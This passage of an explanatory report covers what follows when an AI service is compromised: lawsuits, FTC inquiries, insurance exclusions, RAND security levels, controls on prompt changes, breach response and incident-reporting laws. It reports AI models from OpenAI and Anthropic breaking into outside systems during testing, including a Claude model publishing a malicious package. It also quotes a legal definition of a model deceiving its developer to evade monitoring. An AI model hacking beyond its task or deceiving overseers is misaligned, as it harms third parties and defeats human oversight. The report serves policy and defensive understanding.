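which OpenAI would hardly notice. If the court instead counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californians, it would be

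1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

California courts sometimes count violations in the thousands. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh.

The nuisance claim is harder to predict. California's courts accepted a similar theory against makers of lead paint, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021. In both cases the companies had sold the harmful product to the public, whereas OpenAI was testing models it hadn't released.

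*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. It cites ignored warnings, a badly isolated system and public promises that didn't match the company's records. Lawyers would look for the same things after a foreign attack. The misleading-statement claim would also be harder to answer by blaming the attacker, because the attacker's identity doesn't affect whether a security promise was false when the developer made it.

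### The FTC's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, is also investigating AI developers. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents that the companies hadn't previously disclosed. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) then reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that each demand is over 50 pages long. The demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency plans to make senior executives testify.

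A demand for documents isn't an accusation, and the FTC hasn't announced any finding against either company. But the FTC can sue a company for poor security even when the company was itself the victim of a hack. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The FTC sued Wyndham, and in 2015 a federal appeals court let the case continue because a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm even if criminals caused it more directly. Wyndham settled without paying a fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can impose a twenty-year order with large penalties for breaking it.

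The FTC's interest in marketing suggests that it will compare the companies' promises with their records, as California is doing. A state-linked break-in would give the FTC another reason to request those records.

### How naming a state can cost a developer its insurance

Insurers have long refused to cover wars, because a war can damage so many customers at once that no premium would cover the losses. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware raised the question of whether this exclusion applies to cyberattacks. Unit 74455 of Russia's military intelligence agency, the unit later charged over Olympic Destroyer, released it through an update to Ukrainian tax software, and it spread worldwide. The drug company Merck lost about 40,000 computers and put its losses at $1.4 billion.

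Merck's property insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges held that people would ordinarily read the phrase to mean military action, which did not include a malware attack on a drug company. The remaining insurers, with about $700 million at stake, settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

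The ruling was about older policy wording, and insurers have since written new clauses. Lloyd's of London, the largest specialist insurance market, required its insurers to exclude some state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, the exclusion must cover attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function or defend itself. An altered chatbot probably wouldn't do that, but insurers may choose a broader exclusion. The strictest of the model clauses published for the London market excludes every loss from a state's cyber operation. Its definition of a cyber operation includes manipulating information on a computer in another country, which would cover an edited prompt.

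These clauses generally apply to attacks by a state or on its behalf, which is narrower than "state-linked" as used here. A "state-ordered" attack on Healey's scale would qualify, but a "state-ignored" one probably wouldn't. The insurer has to prove the connection to the state. Under several of the model clauses, the main evidence is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are has blamed another state. If it hasn't, the insurer can draw reasonable inferences from other evidence, which could include the developer's own announcement.

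A developer therefore has conflicting reasons to talk about the attacker. It would like a jury to believe that a foreign intelligence service broke in, but it would like its insurer to believe that ordinary criminals did. Suppose that its policy pays up to $300 million, and that publicly blaming a state raises the insurer's chance of avoiding payment from 10 to 50 per cent. The accusation then has an expected cost of

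(0.5 − 0.1) × $300 million = $120 million.

The probabilities are invented, but the defence is worth so little in the cases above that a developer might well end up worse off by using it. This gives the developer another reason to read the policy before publishing anything, and to publish only what it can support. It does not justify lying to the insurer, which can refuse to pay a dishonest claim.

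Some policies may exclude AI altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, an American company that writes standard insurance forms, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October to sell shares to the public. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Companies write these passages partly to protect themselves, because an investor who was warned has a weaker case, as Engelmayer's ruling on SolarWinds showed. The passages list what could go wrong without estimating how likely it is.

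*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes model weights as valuable targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. The prospectus also warns that the company could face regulatory action, lost business and damage to its reputation if it fails to keep foreign states from accessing or misusing its technology, and that a "perceived failure" could be enough. Anthropic would therefore have trouble arguing in court that it hadn't expected such an attack.

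Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) quotes a further warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise.

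Insurance can run out well before a catastrophe. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance didn't fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit, and the rising cost of insuring its directors. If Anthropic had given the pharmacy such an indemnity, and it covered this kind of claim, Anthropic could have to pay the bill, however large.

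Anthropic could afford a settlement the size of those in past breaches. EconoTimes reports that the company had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly $90 million a day, so the entire $700 million Equifax settlement would equal about eight days of revenue. Anthropic also reported a large loss for the same period, so it wouldn't be paying out of profits, and losing customers might be a bigger threat.

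### What happens to share prices and customers

Most breaches have little effect on share prices. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that successful cyberattacks hurt large American companies mainly when the attackers took customers' personal financial information. Those companies lost about 1 per cent of their market value in the three days around the announcement, and their sales grew more slowly afterwards. Romanosky, an economist at RAND, estimated in 2016 that a typical cyber incident costs a company about 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue.

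Some companies have lost much more value than the average after a breach. Equifax shares fell by about a third within ten days of the company announcing its breach in September 2017, and took about two years to recover. Its chief executive left that month. SolarWinds shares fell around 40 per cent in a week. Verizon was buying Yahoo's internet business when Yahoo disclosed its breaches, and Verizon cut the price by $350 million, three times what Yahoo's users later received.

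Customers often leave more slowly than they expect to. In a 2016 RAND survey, 11 per cent of people who had received notice of a breach stopped dealing with the company. About nine in ten SolarWinds customers whose maintenance contracts were due to expire in 2021 renewed them. But replacing network software takes months, whereas a ChatGPT user can open a rival's chatbot in a minute. A 2018 study of one retailer by Janakiraman and colleagues found that customers whose data had been exposed cut their spending by about a third compared with other customers. Many moved to parts of the business that the breach hadn't affected.

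All these figures come from data theft or spying, whose effects customers usually can't feel. A company whose product injures its customers could lose them much faster. In 1982 somebody put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in Chicago-area shops and killed seven people. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from about 35 per cent to 8 per cent within weeks. Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made the capsules, recalled some 31 million bottles, brought the product back in sealed packaging and regained most of its share within a year. Nobody was ever convicted of the murders, but the victims' families sued the company for not making the packaging harder to tamper with, and it settled in 1991.

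Tylenol recovered partly because the public quickly accepted that an outsider had poisoned the capsules. Chemists could find cyanide in a bottle, and shoppers could check the new seal themselves. An AI developer would have to ask customers to trust its logs, or an assessor who had seen them. Customers might switch to a competitor before the assessor finished.

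## How developers protect their services and respond to a breach

The pharmacy chatbot's developer would have avoided most of these costs if the intruder had been unable to edit the prompt, or if staff had reversed the edit within minutes. The best-known security guide for AI developers is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024). It is based on interviews with 32 experts and grades a developer's defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker those defences would probably stop.

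### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Representative measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Two-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
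| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers, who can run over a hundred a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, hardware-protected logs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | A completely isolated network except for production use, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

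Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The largest change comes at SL4, where RAND no longer relies on software for the most important protections, because state hackers may know of flaws that the software's makers don't.

The limit on outgoing data shows how a hardware protection works. A leading model's weights take up terabytes. Suppose the hardware lets out at most one megabyte a second. An intruder copying two terabytes would need

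2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days, even if they controlled every program on the server. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others thought they would fail to stop thieves while getting in the way of legitimate work.

The experts disagreed even more about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

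### The December 2026 assessment

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below security level three (SL3). Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives a detailed account of the story.

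Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is hard to reconcile with a report by the Israeli news site ynet that the assessments took place at the two companies. Reuters couldn't verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, put the companies "below" level three in the summary but "at or below" it in the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) described another mismatch between the rating, which applies to the companies, and the warning about hackers, which applies to their AI systems.

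The exact grade is doubtful because a reviewer without internal access can't count the copies of a model's weights or check who can read them. There is also no agreed pass mark, since RAND describes its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

The broader finding, that neither company could reliably keep out a capable state, is much better supported, because Anthropic had already conceded it. According to Faisal, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes state attackers who use chains of unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no leading developer is secure against such attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had also estimated that leading developers were at roughly SL3.

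### What the levels leave out

RAND limited its study to the theft, copying or imitation of model weights and explicitly excluded the poisoning of training data, though it acknowledged that integrity and availability also matter. Faisal, however, describes RAND's scale as covering tampering as well as theft.

Some of the measures in *Securing AI Model Weights* would also help against tampering. Requiring several people to approve sensitive actions makes it harder to swap a model's weights, as does the SL3 practice of regularly comparing running systems with a known good copy. Limiting outgoing data would not help, because an intruder can change a system prompt by sending in a single sentence. A developer could reach SL4 for its weights and still keep its system prompts on a settings page that two hundred employees can edit.

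The highest security level, SL5, could make an outage last longer because staff might not be allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network to repair an urgent fault.

Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent scale for integrity. They want NIST, the US standards agency, to write voluntary guidance, and teams from American intelligence agencies to test developers' defences by attacking them. RAND has since extended its own scale in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which proposes five levels for protecting the know-how behind AI systems. An employee can give away that know-how in a short conversation. The study is also about keeping secrets, so there is still no scale for protecting against tampering.

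### Spies on the staff

An employee with permission to change a model can compromise it without breaking in. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into how companies guard against this. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, and says it vets people strictly. At Meta, employees outside the Superintelligence Lab can't enter the building that houses it, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

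Anthropic told investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it, and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they joined.

A background check may not expose an applicant who has stolen a real person's identity. In 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a remote software engineer. He had passed four video interviews and a background check under a stolen American identity. KnowBe4 caught him because his new work laptop began loading malware as soon as he received it. A more patient spy would have avoided this early detection by doing his job well for a year first.

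Developers therefore also monitor people after hiring them, but spies are so rare that most of the employees flagged will be honest. If 2 of a developer's 5,000 employees were spies, and its monitoring flagged 90 per cent of spies and 1 per cent of honest staff each year, it would flag about 2 spies and 50 honest people. A flagged employee would have less than a 4 per cent chance of being a spy, which justifies a discreet check but not dismissal. If managers treat a flag as proof, or a foreign passport as grounds for suspicion, they will drive away researchers the company needs.

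Giving fewer people access in the first place is more reliable. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The limits have to include contractors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began.

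### Controls on changing a live model

A developer can make it hard for any single person, whether a spy or a thief with a stolen password, to change what users receive. For a new system prompt, the process might work like this:

1. An engineer submits the exact new wording.
2. A second person reads it and approves it from a separate account, using a physical security key.
3. The release system calculates checksums for the approved weights, prompt and filters, and signs the list with a key that neither person holds.
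4. Each server compares its files with the signed list and won't load anything that doesn't match.
5. The system records the change and both names in a log.

The log needs protection too, since an intruder would want to erase the entry. A common method links the entries together. If H computes a checksum, the checksum of entry n is

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁).

Because each checksum depends on the one before, altering an old entry changes every later checksum. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer must either leave a recent checksum with an outsider or protect the log with hardware, as in RAND's SL4.

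Two-person approval fails if the second person approves without reading, or if one phishing campaign deceives both people. It also fails if staff can skip it, as xAI says somebody did when changing Grok's prompt. RAND's SL3 measures include enforcing security rules through software instead of relying on employees to follow them.

Emergencies are the usual excuse for bypassing approval rules. If a chatbot is giving dangerous advice at three in the morning, the second approver may be asleep. To allow a quick response, the developer can let one person restore a recent signed version but never introduce a new one. It should limit how far back that person can go, because an intruder could otherwise restore an old version with a known weakness.

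These controls cover only what the developer runs, so the pharmacy would need similar ones for its own system prompt.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

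Under its security commitment, each developer states which attackers its defences should stop. The list must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state, roughly the attackers that RAND's SL3 covers. It must also include any other attackers the developer expects, so a company that publicly warns of Chinese spies would struggle to justify leaving them out.

The code lists measures, most of which protect weights that the developer hasn't made public. Developers should encrypt stored weights, keep a register of where copies are, and review who has access at least every six months. They should also run background checks on people who could read or change the weights. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

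Tampering gets less attention than theft, though the code mentions sabotage and suggests checking training data for signs of it. The commitment also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are freely available. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download something better, but less sense for tampering, because millions of people may still be getting advice from an older model.

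### The move to new cryptography

Signed weights are useful only if nobody can forge the signature. Faisal reports that on 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Three days later, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

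The two companies didn't name the algorithms. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their move to those standards to the first half of 2027. Mehta's description of software "capable of breaking certain encryption standards" goes further than the companies' statement.

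New encryption in 2027 won't protect conversations copied in 2026. Spies can copy encrypted conversations now and decrypt them when they have the means, a method that ynet calls "harvest now, decrypt later". Signatures are easier to repair, because a developer can re-sign its existing weights and logs under the new standard while it still trusts them. It must then stop its servers from accepting the old signatures, or a forger could keep using them.

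### Responding to a break-in

Suppose the developer discovers that an intruder has got past these controls and edited its settings, and that the pharmacy's chatbot is giving dangerous advice. Its first job is to contain the breach. Staff take the chatbot offline or switch it to a fixed message, disable the accounts the intruder used, and end every open session, because changing a password doesn't always log an intruder out. Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a few days so they can find every way in and close them all at once. Waiting is reasonable if the intruder is only reading files, but it is too dangerous when patients are taking the wrong painkillers.

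A slow response can also harm other companies. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' attack on Hugging Face, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

Staff should preserve evidence before rebuilding. Turning off a server erases its memory, so staff first disconnect it from the network and copy its memory and disks. They also save the altered prompt and stop the automatic deletion of logs, including logs held by hosts and customers.

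Complete records matter because they let a developer correct a flawed investigation. Anthropic could correct its review of break-ins by its own models in 2026 only because it had kept the transcripts. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, an omission staff noticed in August while preparing material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

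The third job is to restore a clean version. The intruder may have been inside for months before editing the prompt, so even a recent copy may not be safe. Staff should choose a version from before the first sign of the intrusion, check its signature, and test it on old requests. They should replace stolen credentials before the chatbot goes back online, or the intruder could repeat the edit. If the training data is suspect, the newest clean version may be an older and less capable model.

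The developer can then give users a full account, but an urgent warning shouldn't wait that long. The pharmacy should tell patients to stop following the advice as soon as it knows the advice is dangerous, even if nobody yet knows why. A later notice can give the affected dates, what investigators still don't know, and when they expect to say more.

Anthropic published quickly and then corrected itself. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August while the investigation continued, it admitted a failure of operational security and described changes it had already made. The account of the fourth incident followed on 9 September.

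Anthropic says it missed the transcripts partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. It was still right not to wait until September, because in one of the first three incidents a Claude model had published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems, and their owners needed to know.

### Naming a state early

A developer that suspects a foreign government of a breach has some good reasons to name it at once. Doing so could help other companies prepare for attacks by the same hackers, make the accused government hesitate before trying again, and stop rumours that the developer simply built a bad product.

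Other companies benefit mostly from the technical details of a breach, which the developer can publish without accusing anyone. A rival can block a malicious server whether it belongs to a spy agency or a criminal gang. If the attack resembles a known group's, naming the group can also help, because defenders can look up its usual methods. Knowing which government is behind the group adds little to that.

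Publicly accusing a state of a breach is useful mainly to diplomats, who can impose sanctions or expel officials. But their governments will want to examine the evidence first, so the developer loses little by sharing the evidence with them privately and waiting. A wrong accusation could start a diplomatic dispute that a later correction wouldn't end.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models are another reason to wait before blaming a state, since an apparent foreign attack may be a test that got out of control. A developer should name a state early only if the evidence is already strong and delay would put people in danger.

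### The price of stronger security

Developers would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can access to keep out a capable state, according to Rosen's comments in Mehta. Each of these measures would slow their work. A researcher who must ask permission to use a model will run fewer experiments, and an isolated network makes it harder to install new software. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

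A developer might rationally decide against them even when the public would benefit. Suppose that stronger security costs $2 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a major theft by five percentage points. If a theft would cost the developer $20 billion, the measures save it an expected

0.05 × $20 billion = $1 billion,

which is less than they cost. If the theft would also cost everyone else $100 billion, the total expected saving is

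0.05 × $120 billion = $6 billion.

The figures are invented, but the gap between them is the main argument for regulation. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". RAND thanked her for contributing ideas to the 2024 study, so she isn't a wholly independent judge of RAND's scale. A rule that covered every leading developer would also ease their fear of falling behind competitors, but it wouldn't slow developers in countries that ignored it.

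Others want governments to share the work. Rosen thinks companies need classified threat assessments and government expertise. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, the highest level. The 2024 study, which Nevo co-wrote, warned that parts of SL5 could take years to build. The first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for data-centre rules that preserve as much productivity as possible.

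The controls that would have protected the pharmacy's patients are much cheaper, because they don't require a new data centre or an isolated research team. A second approver may take ten minutes to read a new prompt, and a server can check a signature far faster than it can load a model. These controls wouldn't stop the best state hackers, who might take over the release system, but those hackers would have to do much more than steal one employee's password.

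## Reporting a compromise to governments, customers and investors

While a developer's engineers restore a clean version of the chatbot, its lawyers have to work out whom to tell. Several laws may apply. Under American state AI laws, the duty to report depends mostly on whether anyone died or was hurt. Under European product law it depends on whether users are at risk, and under American securities law on whether a shareholder would care.

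### The laws in December 2026

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority | In force since January 2026 |
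| New York, RAISE Act | The same, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
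| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A severe security incident, or a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, in a digital product | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details, a final report later | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Reporting duty since September 2026 |
| SEC rule | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, on Form 8-K | In force since December 2023 |
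| CIRCIA, for US critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Draft rule in 2024; target for the final rule later moved to May 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the RAISE Act, copies that threshold and California's definition of a critical safety incident. A developer that alerts the police within 24 hours must still report to New York's new office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of at most $1 million in California, about what Anthropic took in every sixteen minutes in the first half of 2026. In New York, the maximum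 for a repeated violation is $3 million.

Illinois has a third law on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* says developers will have 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, to report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. Many of the law's duties don't begin until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

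Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes two reporting duties in the EU's AI Act. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as some AI in medical devices, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems to December 2027 or later. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models, so it matters more to a leading developer now. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines for reporting under Article 55. That reporting is mandatory even for developers who don't adopt the code, which is voluntary, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out.

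The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products and the remote servers they need to work. It should therefore cover a chatbot's phone app and the servers behind it, but probably not a chatbot that people reach only through a browser.

The SEC's rule covers companies that file regular reports with the regulator. Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) already do, and Anthropic will once its share registration takes effect. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

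The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but it does not require companies to report incidents until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for that rule. The draft rule would cover many companies that sell software or computing services to the federal government, possibly including the leading AI developers.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

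SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

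A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

A foreign spy agency could therefore copy all the weights of America's best model without triggering a report under the first definition, as long as nobody was hurt. The law also does not count a fall in the developer's share price as property damage, so a state that wanted only to ruin the company could succeed without causing a reportable incident.

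It's harder to tell whether the law covers the pharmacy's rewritten prompt. The first definition doesn't apply, because changing a prompt doesn't change the weights. The third might, because the law doesn't define "loss of control", and a model that follows an intruder's instructions is arguably out of its developer's control. But the legislature's findings list loss of control separately from malicious uses such as hacking, which suggests that lawmakers meant a model acting on its own. If an intruder's changes to a prompt had put people in hospital, the developer would be wise to report it anyway.

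Poisoned training data raises a similar problem. The developer itself changed the weights by training on the data, without knowing it was poisoned. A court would have to decide whether that was an "unauthorized" modification.

SB 53's reporting threshold is so high that California concluded the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't meet it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), then asked for it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about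 serious incidents.

The law's annual review may not fix this. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the law doesn't require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Anthropic's proposed definition

Anthropic (2026) proposed a different definition in June, in a policy framework written mainly for the US federal government. A developer would report any theft of a covered model's weights, or any "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of them, even if nobody was hurt. The other three kinds of incident would stay much the same as in SB 53. The 15-day period would start once the developer reasonably believed that an incident had occurred.

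Anthropic's wording would remove the worst gap in SB 53 but create a smaller one. SB 53 covers unauthorised access whatever the motive, while Anthropic's wording leaves out access without theft or alteration and covers alterations only if they were malicious. Investigators often can't tell at first whether an alteration was malicious. A broader rule would cover any unauthorised change to the weights of a model that the public is using, and let the developer explain the motive later.

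Neither definition mentions system prompts, filters or signing certificates. The table compares four kinds of incident, assuming in each case that the law applies to the company and the product.

| Law or proposal | Altered weights | Changed system prompt | Stolen signing certificate | Outage | Must somebody be injured first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | If it causes death or injury | Unclear, and only if it causes death or injury | No | No, short of a catastrophe | Usually |
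| EU code | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | If it leads to serious harm or is a serious breach | Probably not | If it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably | Probably, if it affects important functions | Probably, if it could spread malware | If an incident disables important functions | No |
| SEC rule | If material | If material | If material | If unauthorised and material | No |
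| CIRCIA draft | If substantial | If substantial | If the intrusion was substantial | If substantial | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | If deliberate and malicious | Unclear, and only if it causes death or injury | No | No, short of a catastrophe | Not for stolen or altered weights; usually for the rest |

The code of practice is the broadest of the AI-specific rules because reporting depends on the harm a model contributed to, and a prompt can do as much damage as a changed weight. Developers must also report if they reasonably suspect that a model caused the harm, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, but the code adds them, with the five-day deadline described in BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that it doesn't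 have to report a theft of weights that led to no further harm.

Only the Cyber Resilience Act deals well with a stolen certificate. Under that law, an incident is severe if it is "capable of" introducing malicious code into a product or a user's systems, even if it hasn't done so. OpenAI's two possible certificate thefts happened before the reporting duty began. A similar incident today could require a warning within 24 hours, well before a forensics firm had worked out whether anyone took the certificate.

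### A hypothetical fortnight

This example is invented, and it assumes that CIRCIA's final rule isn't yet in force. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027, a developer finds that the weights on its servers don't match the signed record. The same morning, the pharmacy reports that four patients who followed the chatbot's advice are in hospital. The malware resembles malware used by a state-linked group. The developer is listed on an American stock exchange, operates in California and New York, sells a phone app in Europe that uses the same model, and has signed the EU code. One of the patients used that app in Lyon.

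- **Tuesday 2 February, 9 a.m.** Patients may still be following the advice, so there is an imminent risk of death. California and New York require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning by the same time, including whether the developer suspects a malicious act.
- **Thursday 4 February, 9 a.m.** New York's full report is due, along with the more detailed European notice. If the intruder also copied Europeans' conversations, data-protection law requires a report to a privacy regulator.
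- **Saturday 6 February.** The EU code's report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due.
- **Tuesday 9 February.** The company must tell investors, if its executives decided on Wednesday 3 February that the incident was material.
- **Tuesday 16 February.** California's report is due, as is the EU code's report on serious harm to health. If a patient died, the code would allow only ten days from when the developer learned of the model's involvement.

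The early deadlines arrive before the investigation can answer the questions they depend on. On Tuesday nobody knows whether the altered weights caused the four injuries, and the state definitions apply only if they did. In California the developer could argue that it hasn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has proved the connection, which might take weeks. New York prevents this by starting the clock when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the governor first proposed California's approach, which requires companies to report only definite incidents, and that legislators persuaded her to change it.

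Both states let the developer amend its report, so the first version could state only that somebody altered the weights, that four people are in hospital, and that the cause is still unknown. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains that in Europe, signatories of the code send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. That report includes the root cause, which replaying old requests might have helped to establish by then.

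The filing with the SEC is riskier because it is public, and investors can sue over a misleading statement. The company can leave out details of its defences that would hinder its response if published. But it must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether the incident is material, so it can't postpone the filing by delaying that decision.

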